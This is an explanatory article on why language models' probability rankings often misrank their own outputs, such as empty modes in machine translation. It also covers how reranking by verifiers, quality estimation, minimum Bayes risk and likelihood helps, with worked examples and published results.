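# Why language models misrank their own outputs, and how far reranking helps

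## How a language model ranks its outputs, and what a reranker does

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. The model thereby assigns a probability to every text it could produce, which ranks those texts from most to least likely. This ranking often disagrees with what the user needs. For example, a program that crashes can have a higher probability than one that works. Reranking addresses this by having the model, called the generator, produce several complete outputs, called candidates, for the same input. The system then scores the candidates by some other measure and returns the one with the best score.

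### From token probabilities to a score for the whole output

A generator works in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the prompt (the user's input) together with everything written so far, and computes a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. A special token ends the output. The chain rule of probability combines these steps into one probability for a whole candidate y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given a prompt x:

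p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to hold accurately, so programs add logarithms instead. The result is the log-probability score:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The score is a sum of token log-probabilities, so it is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more likely candidate. Each additional token adds a negative or zero term, which puts long candidates at a disadvantage. The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the mean log-probability. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare examination questions, uses the mean log-probability to choose among answer options of different lengths.

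Decoding turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every position. It can miss the most likely complete output, because a likely first token may lead to unlikely continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the first token is either GUESS or PLAN. Greedy decoding takes GUESS because it is the more likely first token, but the most likely complete output begins with PLAN and reaches the correct answer.

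Beam search with a beam width of K extends each of K unfinished outputs by every possible next token and keeps the K extensions with the highest summed log-probability. Greedy decoding is the case K = 1. An unlimited beam would find the mode, which is the output the generator gives the highest probability. Finding the mode is not always desirable, because in machine translation it is often an empty string.

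Sampling draws each next token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different candidates. A temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, their ratio is 1.2 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 1.44 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Some systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping only the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p sampling).

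### Three candidates and two wrong choices

Suppose that a generator has produced three candidates for one prompt, and that only B is correct. C is wrong and repeats itself.

| Candidate | Tokens | First token | Each later token | Log-probability score | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.52 | −0.38 |
| B (correct) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −1.75 | −0.22 |
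| C (wrong, repetitive) | 20 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.80 | −0.09 |

For A, the sum is ln 0.30 + 3 × ln 0.90, or −1.20 − 0.32. Ranking by the sum puts A first, mostly because its opening token is more probable than B's and partly because A is shorter. B's later tokens are each more probable than A's, but B has seven of them, which lower its sum by 0.36, while A's three lower its sum by 0.32.

Ranking by the mean puts C first, so neither ranking returns B. Repetition makes text easy to predict, so nineteen of C's tokens have probabilities close to 1, and dividing by twenty reduces the contribution of its improbable opening to 0.08.

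A wider search does not help either. If these were the only three candidates, a beam of width two would drop C at the first token, and choosing between the other two by mean log-probability would return B. A beam of width three would keep C and return it.

### Why imitation does not rank by success

The numbers above are invented, but the way developers train generators gives a general reason to expect such cases. In pretraining, the longest phase, they adjust the network to raise the probability of a very large body of existing text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write the quantity to minimise as the average of −log p(y | x) over the training text. Up to a constant, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two are identical.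 In later phases, developers minimise the same quantity on curated text and on demonstrations of good answers.

At zero divergence, a generator would give each output a probability equal to how often people write it after that prompt. If sixty out of a hundred people answering a question made the same mistake in the same words, the generator would give that mistake a probability of 0.60 and rank it first. The training objective has no term for whether an answer is right or a program runs.

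Ranking by probability can put a wrong answer first even when most writers are right. Suppose seventy of the hundred writers answer correctly, each in different words, while the other thirty all write the same wrong sentence. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.01, and the wrong sentence has a probability of 0.30. The most probable output is wrong, although a single random draw would be right 70% of the time. Programs and translations are especially prone to this problem because they can be written in so many acceptable ways.

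A related problem arises when a model imitates flaws in its prompt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) observed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that their Codex models wrote worse code than they were capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs.

Real language models also imitate their training text imperfectly, which adds errors that the text never contained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that minimising the pretraining objective produces errors even when the training data has none. If a fact follows no pattern, a model can only learn it by memorising it. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect the model to make false statements on at least 20% of birthday facts.

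Reinforcement learning, which developers now usually add, substantially qualifies this argument. The model writes its own outputs, a checker marks them as successes or failures, and training makes the successes more probable. Song and colleagues show that one such method, MaxRL, also fits likelihoods, but its target is the model's own successful outputs. Failed outputs have no weight in that target, so success affects how the trained model ranks its outputs. This works only where a checker exists, and a prompt contributes nothing to the update if every sampled output fails. How much disagreement remains after such training has to be measured.

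### Does a likelier candidate tend to be right?

Researchers often measure a ranking by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance that a randomly drawn correct candidate scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5. In the example above, B scores higher than C but lower than A on the sum, and higher than A but lower than C on the mean, so both scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

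When a score is used to choose among candidates, AUROC must compare correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling answers across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose an easy question has nine correct answers out of ten, and all ten score one, while a hard question has one correct answer out of ten, and all ten score zero. AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because every answer has the same score, and a selector could do no better than chance.

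Much of the apparent contradiction in the evidence comes from the difference between comparing answers across prompts and comparing answers to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared log-probability with correctness for models of up to about eight billion parameters on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction-following. Across different prompts, likelier answers were often more accurate because the models gave higher probabilities to their answers on questions they could handle. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, the relation mostly vanished, with correlations spread symmetrically around zero for models with and without further training after pretraining. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

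Zhou and colleagues found the same division with four measures of certainty, all based on how strongly the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. In all five models they tested, every measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, computed the AUROC of certainty scores within each problem for five reasoning models on mathematics and science. It was often near 0.5 on the harder combinations of model and benchmark, and reached about 0.7 only on some easier ones. For Ministral3-14B, a score that averages certainty over the whole answer had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.41 on all four benchmarks, so wrong answers tended to get higher certainty scores than right ones. These scores measure certainty rather than the log-probability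 of the tokens actually written, so the results support Zenn and Geiping's finding but do not replicate it.

Other researchers hold the opposite view. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states that, among continuations of a fixed prompt, those with higher probability under the base model (the model straight after pretraining) tend to be correct more often. The evidence comes from sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α greater than one and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time and without accounting for what text is likely to follow each token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from the power distribution without further training and got results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of reinforcement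 learning. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, report that on 250 MATH500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 66.8% with one ordinary sample and 79.2% with an approximate sample from the power distribution.

This can work when the correct answer is already the most likely single answer. For example, if a correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, an ordinary draw is right 30% of the time, but with α = 4 the correct answer's share rises to 92%. Applying the same power to A, B and C lowers the correct candidate's share of the three from 31% to 23%.

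According to Zenn and Geiping, as α rises, a prompt's average accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability among its outputs. Sharpening therefore helps when that covariance is positive and hurts when it is negative. This is consistent with the large gains on MATH500 and the weak results elsewhere, since MATH500 is the benchmark on which Zenn and Geiping also found a positive relation within prompts. They also found that the relation tends to be stronger for prompts the model already answers correctly most of the time. Probability therefore tends to be least reliable on hard prompts, where choosing well among candidates would help most.

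### What a reranker adds

A reranker replaces or supplements the generator's ranking with one based on a score closer to what the user wants. *EEL* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into two steps, generating a set of candidates and then returning the one the reranker scores highest. The outcome depends on the quality of the set and on how well the score approximates the real goal.

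A reranker can score candidates in many ways. A verifier estimates whether a candidate is correct. A reward model, trained on human comparisons, predicts which answer people would prefer. Minimum Bayes risk selection needs no trained judge and returns the candidate that agrees most, on average, with the others. Mean log-probability also works as a simple reranker when applied to finished candidates. Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and returning the one the reranker scores highest.

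Reranking is older than large language models. In the 1990s, Rayner, Carter and colleagues trained a program to reorder a speech recogniser's n-best list, its n most probable transcriptions, and described the work in *Combining Knowledge Sources*. Collins (2000) applied the idea to the grammatical analysis of sentences in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, and named speech recognition and machine translation among its other possible uses. Statistical translation systems later adopted the same design.

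### Coverage, the oracle and two kinds of failure

To judge a reranker, we need to know how good its candidates were. The baseline is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single randomly drawn candidate solves. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates is correct.

If each draw for a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It is tempting to put the observed success rate into this formula, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. They generate n candidates per task, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average the following quantity over tasks:

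pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct candidate. With A, B and C as the pool and k = 2, two of the three possible pairs contain B, the only correct candidate, so the estimate is 2/3. Calculating it as 1 − (2/3)² gives 5/9, which is too low because it includes draws in which the same wrong candidate comes up twice.

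The formula for the chance of at least one success in k draws, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has to be applied to each task before averaging across tasks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the other half. With two draws per task, the model solves half the tasks, but putting its average success rate of 1/2 into the formula would give 3/4.

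An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct candidate if there is one. Its accuracy equals coverage, and no real selector can exceed it on the same candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) points out that this ceiling holds even if the draws are not independent. The ceiling is worth computing before building a reranker because, as *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) notes, even a sophisticated selector has little to gain when the oracle is barely better than the reference output.

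The distance between random choice and the oracle gives a common scale for comparing rerankers:

share of the gap closed = (selector − random choice) / (oracle − random choice)

All three accuracies should be measured on the same candidates. The share of the gap closed is 1 for perfect selection, 0 for selection no better than chance, and negative for selection worse than chance. On the single task with A, B and C, random choice succeeds one time in three, the oracle always succeeds, and both log-probability rankings always fail, so each ranking's share is −0.5. Yet their AUROC is 0.5, the same as a random ranking's, because AUROC counts every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, not just the top candidate that the user sees.

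Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use this measure to separate failures to generate a working patch from failures to select one. They had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, write eight patches for each of 500 software repair tasks. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, the oracle over eight reached 79.0%, and their selector reached 76.4%, which closes 78.3% of the gap. (The 67.0% comes from a separate run, not from the eight patches, so the share is slightly approximate.) In 89% of the tasks that remained unsolved, none of the eight patches worked, and in the other 11% the selector passed over a working patch.

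A better reranker could help with only the 11%. The rest require a better generator, more varied candidates, or a procedure that writes new ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa generated new candidates by feeding a verifier's criticisms back into the generator, and solved some programming problems for which every initial candidate had been wrong.

Drawing more candidates raises coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, but the selector still limits accuracy. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the example of a selector that picks a correct candidate 88% of the time when there is one. If each draw has a 10% chance of being correct, coverage is 65% with ten candidates and 99.5% with fifty, but accuracy cannot exceed 88%. This assumes the selector stays equally reliable as the pool grows, even though a larger pool contains more wrong candidates that might outscore a correct one.

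## Machine translation: the most probable output is often empty

A neural machine translation system reads a sentence in one language and computes probabilities for its possible translations into another. For years, developers ran these systems with beam search, assuming that the most probable translation, the mode, was also the best. Beam search only approximates the mode, so if they were right, a more thorough search should give better translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by computing the mode exactly, and found that it was an empty string for just over half of their test sentences.

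### Finding the mode by exact search

No program can check every possible translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne relied instead on the fact that every added token lowers the log-probability score, so an unfinished translation that already scores below a finished one can never end up scoring higher.

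Their program first runs beam search and uses the result's score as a lower bound on the mode's score. It then builds translations by depth-first search, which follows one sequence of tokens as far as possible before backing up to try another. It abandons any sequence whose score falls below the bound, along with all its continuations. When it completes a translation that beats the bound, it keeps that translation and raises the bound to the new score. When no sequences are left to try, the best translation found is certain to be the mode.

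Suppose beam search returns a translation with a score of −9, and the empty translation scores −7. The program always tries the end token first, so it immediately raises the bound from −9 to −7. It can then drop any sequence as soon as its score falls below −7, which often takes only a few tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne measured quality with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A brevity penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The seller has not shipped it yet" and the system writes "The seller has not sent it yet". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six two-word sequences,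 two of the five three-word sequences and one of the four four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 49, although the translation is good. Researchers therefore normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording matter less.

The test set had 2,169 English sentences to translate into German. It came from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose competitions supply many of the field's standard tests. The generator was a Transformer, the type of network also used in large language models.

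| Search method | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search gave usable translations because it often failed to find the mode, the model's most probable output. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne also found empty modes with other networks, for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network and 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned Transformer. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty.

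### Why short translations score higher

The empty translation consists of a single end token, so its score has only one term. If the generator gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the first position, the score is ln 0.001, or −6.9. A good translation with ten tokens plus an end token, each with a probability of 0.5, scores 11 × ln 0.5, or −7.6. The empty translation therefore ranks higher, even though the generator would produce it on average only once in a thousand random draws.

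Longer source sentences make this worse because they can usually be translated in more ways, so each full translation gets a smaller share of the probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) repeated the exact search with a Chinese–English system and found that the most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. The probability of an empty output also fell as the source grew longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single full translation.

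This length bias also explains why wider beams can make translations worse. A beam keeps the empty translation only if its score stays among the K best while the competing translations are still short prefixes with few negative terms in their scores. A narrow beam usually drops it early, but a wider beam keeps more translations that end too soon. As the competing prefixes grow, their scores fall below those of the short translations.

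In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) examined how beam width affects translation quality, using the University of Edinburgh's WMT 2016 systems for eight language pairs. In the older statistical systems, a wider beam typically improved both the model score and the translation. In the neural systems, quality peaked at a width between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), depending on the language pair. Beyond that width, quality fell in almost all cases, mainly because the translations got shorter.

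Dividing the score by the number of tokens raised the best achievable quality in five of Koehn and Knowles's eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in most of them, but beams wider than that still lowered quality. Stahlberg and Byrne tried exact search with the same correction. Because the score per token can rise as a translation gets longer, their simple cutoff no longer worked, and they had to keep a separate bound for every possible length. The search was so slow that they report results for only 48.3% of the test set. Beam search without the correction scored 37.0 BLEU on these sentences and 30.3 on the full set, so they were easier than average.

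On this subset, ordinary exact search scored 27.2, and exact search by mean log-probability scored 36.4. Dividing by length therefore recovered most of the lost score, but it still scored slightly below plain beam search. Setting a minimum length worked less well. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the new most probable translations were only slightly longer than the minimum.

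They then restricted exact search to translations of the same length as beam search's output. Both methods scored 37.0, which means that much of the misranking was between translations of different lengths. Restricting the search to the length of the human reference raised the score to 37.9, although a working system would have no reference to take the length from.

Probability can also misrank translations of similar length. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning "predictably". Beam search returned the literal "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which scored −2.8. A professional translator's version, "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", is one word shorter but scored −18.1 because its wording is less frequent and less direct.

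### Is the mode the wrong thing to look for?

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty modes as a serious error in the generator. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) put much of the blame on searching for the mode, which the field calls maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They argued that a translation system spreads its probability over so many outputs that we can learn almost nothing about the rest from the most probable one.

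To test this, they trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and randomly sampled 1,000 translations of every test sentence. For English and German news, the distinct translations in each sample accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, they accounted for less than 1%. For 47% of the English–German sentences, all 1,000 translations were different. Beam search's output appeared in the sample for fewer than half of the news sentences in either direction, so for many sentences, random sampling from the model would rarely produce it.

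Empty outputs were even rarer. In 1,000 random draws per sentence, at least one appeared for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and those sentences had about 1.2 empty outputs on average. The random translations also matched human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order, whereas beam search's outputs tended to be too short. This suggests that the generator had learned a good deal about translation that its most probable output did not reflect.

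Later work has not disputed these measurements, but a low probability does not by itself make the mode bad. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. A random story would have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. Yet the mode would have no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Random draws can be worse than the mode when there are many ways to go wrong.

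The reverse happens when there are only a few ways to go wrong. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained generator gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below 1/3. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, ε would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would make a bad output the mode, even though a random draw would almost never produce one. Empty outputs and copies of the source can cause this because each takes only one form. Dividing by length would not remove copies, since they are about as long as real translations.

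If a few such outputs outrank good ones, excluding them should leave a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of each exact length up to 12 tokens. These translations were nearly always fluent and relevant when the required length was sufficient. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's result at the length beam search produces, although both experiments covered only cases where exact search was feasible. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also defends a role for methods based on the mode, while accepting that the mode holds little probability. Researchers still disagree about whether to repair the search for a probable output or give it up, but neither side recommends returning the unrestricted mode.

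### Do current language models still have empty modes?

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on three language models with seven billion parameters, using 1,000 general instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were. Most of the remaining empty modes came from open-ended requests, as expected from the argument about the number of good answers. Some nonempty modes were also faulty. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions.

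Instruction training sharply reduced the problem in those models but did not end it. The models date from 2023 and the instructions were not translation tasks, so the figures do not give a rate for today's translation systems. Users rarely see the problem because the usual decoding methods do not find the most probable output. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that most production systems still use beams of 4 to 10. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites recent evidence that beam search also works well for translation by large language models. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), a beam of five consistently gave better translations than sampling for models such as TowerInstruct-7B, but was slower.

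These results show that probability is a useful guide during a limited search but less useful for choosing among translations that are already probable. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) notes that once likelihood passes a certain level, its correlation with quality is generally low. Further training can change this. After the paper's calibration method brought likelihood into line with quality, the model's likelihood predicted quality better than some dedicated scoring models did. Without such training, a system needs a different score to choose among its candidates.

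### Reranking by predicted quality

A quality-estimation (QE) model predicts how good a translation is from the source sentence and the translation, without a human reference. CometKiwi, a widely used example, is a neural network that processes the two sentences together and outputs a single score. To rerank N candidates, the system uses CometKiwi to score each one against the source and returns the highest-scoring candidate.

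The method needs one scoring call per candidate, and even this can take a lot of compute when the QE model is large. In *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking*, Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2024) made fewer calls by predicting the scores of unscored candidates from those of similar ones and scoring only the most promising. With 200 candidates per sentence, about 70 calls gave an average CometKiwi score of 0.8210, compared with 0.8216 for scoring all 200.

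Much of the value of a learned score seems to come from the additional data and parameters behind it. Vassertail and Levy (2022), in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, removed both advantages by training a copy of the translation system to predict the BLEU scores of its own translations. They used this copy to choose among five candidates from beam search. For Romanian to English, choosing by mean log-probability scored 33.48 BLEU, and adding the trained score raised this to 34.06. An oracle that picked the candidate with the best BLEU score reached 37.50. The combined score therefore closed about 14% of the gap between mean log-probability and the oracle. For three other language pairs, it closed between 5% and 10%. These percentages would differ if measured from the BLEU score of a random choice, which the paper does not report.

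### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection can rely on agreement among candidates if the generator's random translations resemble what human translators would write, because they can then stand in for the missing human references. A utility function u(h, r) measures how good candidate h would be if r were the reference. With M sampled translations r₁ to r_M, the score of a candidate is

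MBR score of h = (1/M) × [u(h, r₁) + u(h, r₂) + … + u(h, r_M)]

and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. The same samples usually serve as both candidates and references.

Suppose a generator has produced three translations of a message saying that a seller has not yet sent an order. A simple utility for comparing two translations is twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both.

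| Candidate | Agreement with X | Agreement with Y | Agreement with Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: The seller has not shipped it yet | – | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Y: The seller has not sent it yet | 0.86 | – | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Z: The seller has sent it | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | 0.75 |

X and Y share six words and have fourteen in total, so their agreement is 12/14, or 0.86. Y wins because it is close to both of the others. Z is the shortest candidate and could easily have the highest log-probability score, but it comes last. (Comparing each candidate with itself as well would add the same amount to every total and leave the order unchanged.)

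An empty candidate would share no words with the others and would score zero. Eikema and Aziz recommended MBR because an occasional bad sample does little harm when the rest differ from it. They point out that searching for the mode is a special case of MBR in which the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. With a softer utility, many differently worded translations can raise one another's scores, which solves the problem of probability being split among good answers.

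In this example, Z means the opposite of X and Y, yet its average is almost the same as X's because the utility function counts words, not meaning. If most of the samples had left out "not", MBR would have returned the error. The outcome therefore depends on both the utility function and the generator. For programs, a system can compare what the candidates do when run instead of how they are worded.

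Eikema and Aziz applied MBR to 30 random samples, using METEOR, a metric based on matching words, as the utility. Averaged over all their test sets, a single random translation scored 22.4 METEOR, MBR selection 28.8 and an oracle 32.0. MBR therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between random choice and the oracle, on the metric it was maximising. Beam search, which does not use these samples, scored 28.6. MBR scored higher than beam search for the languages with little training data (26.0 against 24.3) and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1).

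### What professional translators preferred

Freitag and colleagues used a stronger utility, BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. BLEURT can recognise a good translation even when its wording differs from the reference. They drew 1,000 candidates for each sentence, so each sentence took a million comparisons. Professional translators then marked the errors in the chosen outputs, with most major errors counting 5 points and most minor ones 1.

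For English to German, beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence. MBR with two versions of BLEURT averaged 1.57 and 1.66, both significantly better, and a human translation averaged 0.39. MBR cut major errors of inappropriate terminology from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. For German to English, beam search averaged 0.35, and MBR with the better version of BLEURT lowered that to 0.27.

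The preferred translations were much less probable than beam search's output. For English to German, those chosen with the newer BLEURT had an average log-probability score of −24.4, against −11.5 for beam search and −38.0 for the human translation. Judging by BLEU would have led to the wrong conclusion, since it fell from 34.3 for beam search to 25.4 for the MBR output. When Freitag and colleagues ranked the 1,000 candidates by BLEURT against a human reference, the MBR output had a median rank of 8, while beam search's output would have ranked around 181st.

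It is hard to say how close MBR came to perfect selection, because a translation has no single test of correctness. Freitag and colleagues built an oracle that picked the candidate closest to one human reference, and scored its choices against a second, independent reference. The oracle did slightly worse than MBR, which used neither reference. An oracle based on one reference partly selects for that translator's wording.

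The results depended heavily on the utility and the generator. With BLEU as the utility, the error score improved only to 1.86, and with two other overlap-based metrics it was worse than beam search's. When Freitag and colleagues used a generator about a quarter of the size, translators gave MBR an average rating of 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.31 for beam search.

Early QE reranking also failed in their tests. The translators rated beam search 4.47, MBR 4.67, and reranking with each of two QE models only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the chosen translations had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Random sampling produces a few such candidates, and a QE model has to overrate only one of them for reranking to choose it. MBR is partly protected because an unrelated translation rarely agrees with the other candidates.

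### When a metric selects the translation and also grades it

Scoring models have improved since then, but the main objection to using them has also grown stronger. A reranker that searches many candidates for the highest score will find good translations, but also translations whose quality the metric overestimates. If researchers then evaluate the system with the same metric, they count those errors as improvements. This problem, called metric bias, is a form of the over-optimisation that also affects reward models for chat.

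Many researchers tried to avoid the problem by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found this is not enough. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them by MBR or QE reranking with a range of metrics. Selecting with the metric MetricX cut the average error MetricX predicted from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the score on a separately developed metric, XCOMET-XXL, from 82.3 to 85.5.

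Human raters did not confirm these gains. When they marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, translations selected by any single metric were not generally better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of language pair and metric, the selected translations were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics had scored them as significantly better. Agreement between neural metrics is weak evidence of translation quality because they learn from similar data and can make the same errors.

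In one of their examples, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese reply means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Greedy decoding gave an accurate but slightly awkward translation. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother one saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. The rater penalised this translation with 10 points for accuracy, but both metrics scored it better than the greedy one. MetricX compares a translation only with the references, which here were other samples, and not with the source, so a fluent translation with an invented detail can score well if that detail recurs across the samples.

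This result conflicts with the 2021 finding that human raters preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the baseline has changed. Their raters found Gemini's greedy translations better than the professional references, especially in fluency. If most of MBR's earlier gains came from fluency and style, it may now have little room to improve them, while still reducing accuracy. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the study used a single generator and one rater per translation.

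Combining metrics did help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the translations from one such ensemble significantly better than those from greedy decoding, and the ensemble had the best human scores in five of the six language pairs. A translation that benefits from a flaw in one metric is less likely to rank highly on all of them. In the seller example, CometKiwi scored the false translation below the greedy one, and the ensemble picked an accurate translation.

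Teams in the WMT competitions have continued to use reranking. Cheng and colleagues report that five of the 19 systems in the 2024 competition used it, including the best submission, and warn that evaluating with the metric used for reranking can skew the results. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, say that nearly all the top systems in 2024 and 2025 used reranking, either while translating or to build training data. Strong teams evidently find it worthwhile. But competing systems also differ in their generators and training data, so their placings don't show how much reranking contributed.

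*Quit While You're Ahead* provides a more direct test on the WMT 2024 sentences. Its method generates candidates eight at a time and stops when the best reranking score has stabilised, instead of always producing 512. With QE reranking, the full search found translations with higher CometKiwi scores. For two models specialised in translation, however, those translations did worse on ChrF++, which counts overlapping words and sequences of characters, and on GEMBA, in which a language model looks for errors. For the Hy-MT2 model, stopping early lowered the CometKiwi score from 0.837 to 0.829 but improved ChrF++ from 47.7 to 48.8 and GEMBA from −2.37 to −2.03, where zero is best. With MBR reranking, the scores hardly changed. No human ratings were collected, but these results are what we would expect if a longer search found more translations that CometKiwi overrates.

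### Likelihood as a reranker for speech

Probability can still be the best available score for some tasks. In *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026) tested this for the 2026 competition of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). Their model transcribed, translated, summarised or answered questions about long recordings. The reranker received the recording and the instruction but no task label, so one method had to work for all four tasks.

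For each input they produced 17 candidates. Fifteen were random samples, one was the greedy output, and one was a greedy output produced after a program had cut the recording into short segments. Segmenting helps transcription because the model has trouble with long audio, but it harms answers and summaries, which depend on the whole recording.

The table shows the greedy scores and how much each method changed them. A positive change is an improvement except in transcription, where the scores are percentages of wrong words, so lower is better.

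| Method | Transcription errors | Question answering | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 40.8 | 37.2 | 29.4 | 75.3 |
| Likelihood | −24.9 | −11.1 | −8.6 | +0.9 |
| MBR | +3.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Likelihood and MBR combined | −19.3 | −3.3 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Oracle | −32.1 | +14.4 | +3.9 | +6.1 |

In transcription, reranking by likelihood achieved more than three quarters of the improvement over greedy decoding that an oracle would have achieved. It made answers and summaries much worse, largely because it chose the candidate from segmented audio for 22.7% of questions and 34.5% of summaries. That candidate could have a high likelihood without answering the instruction well.

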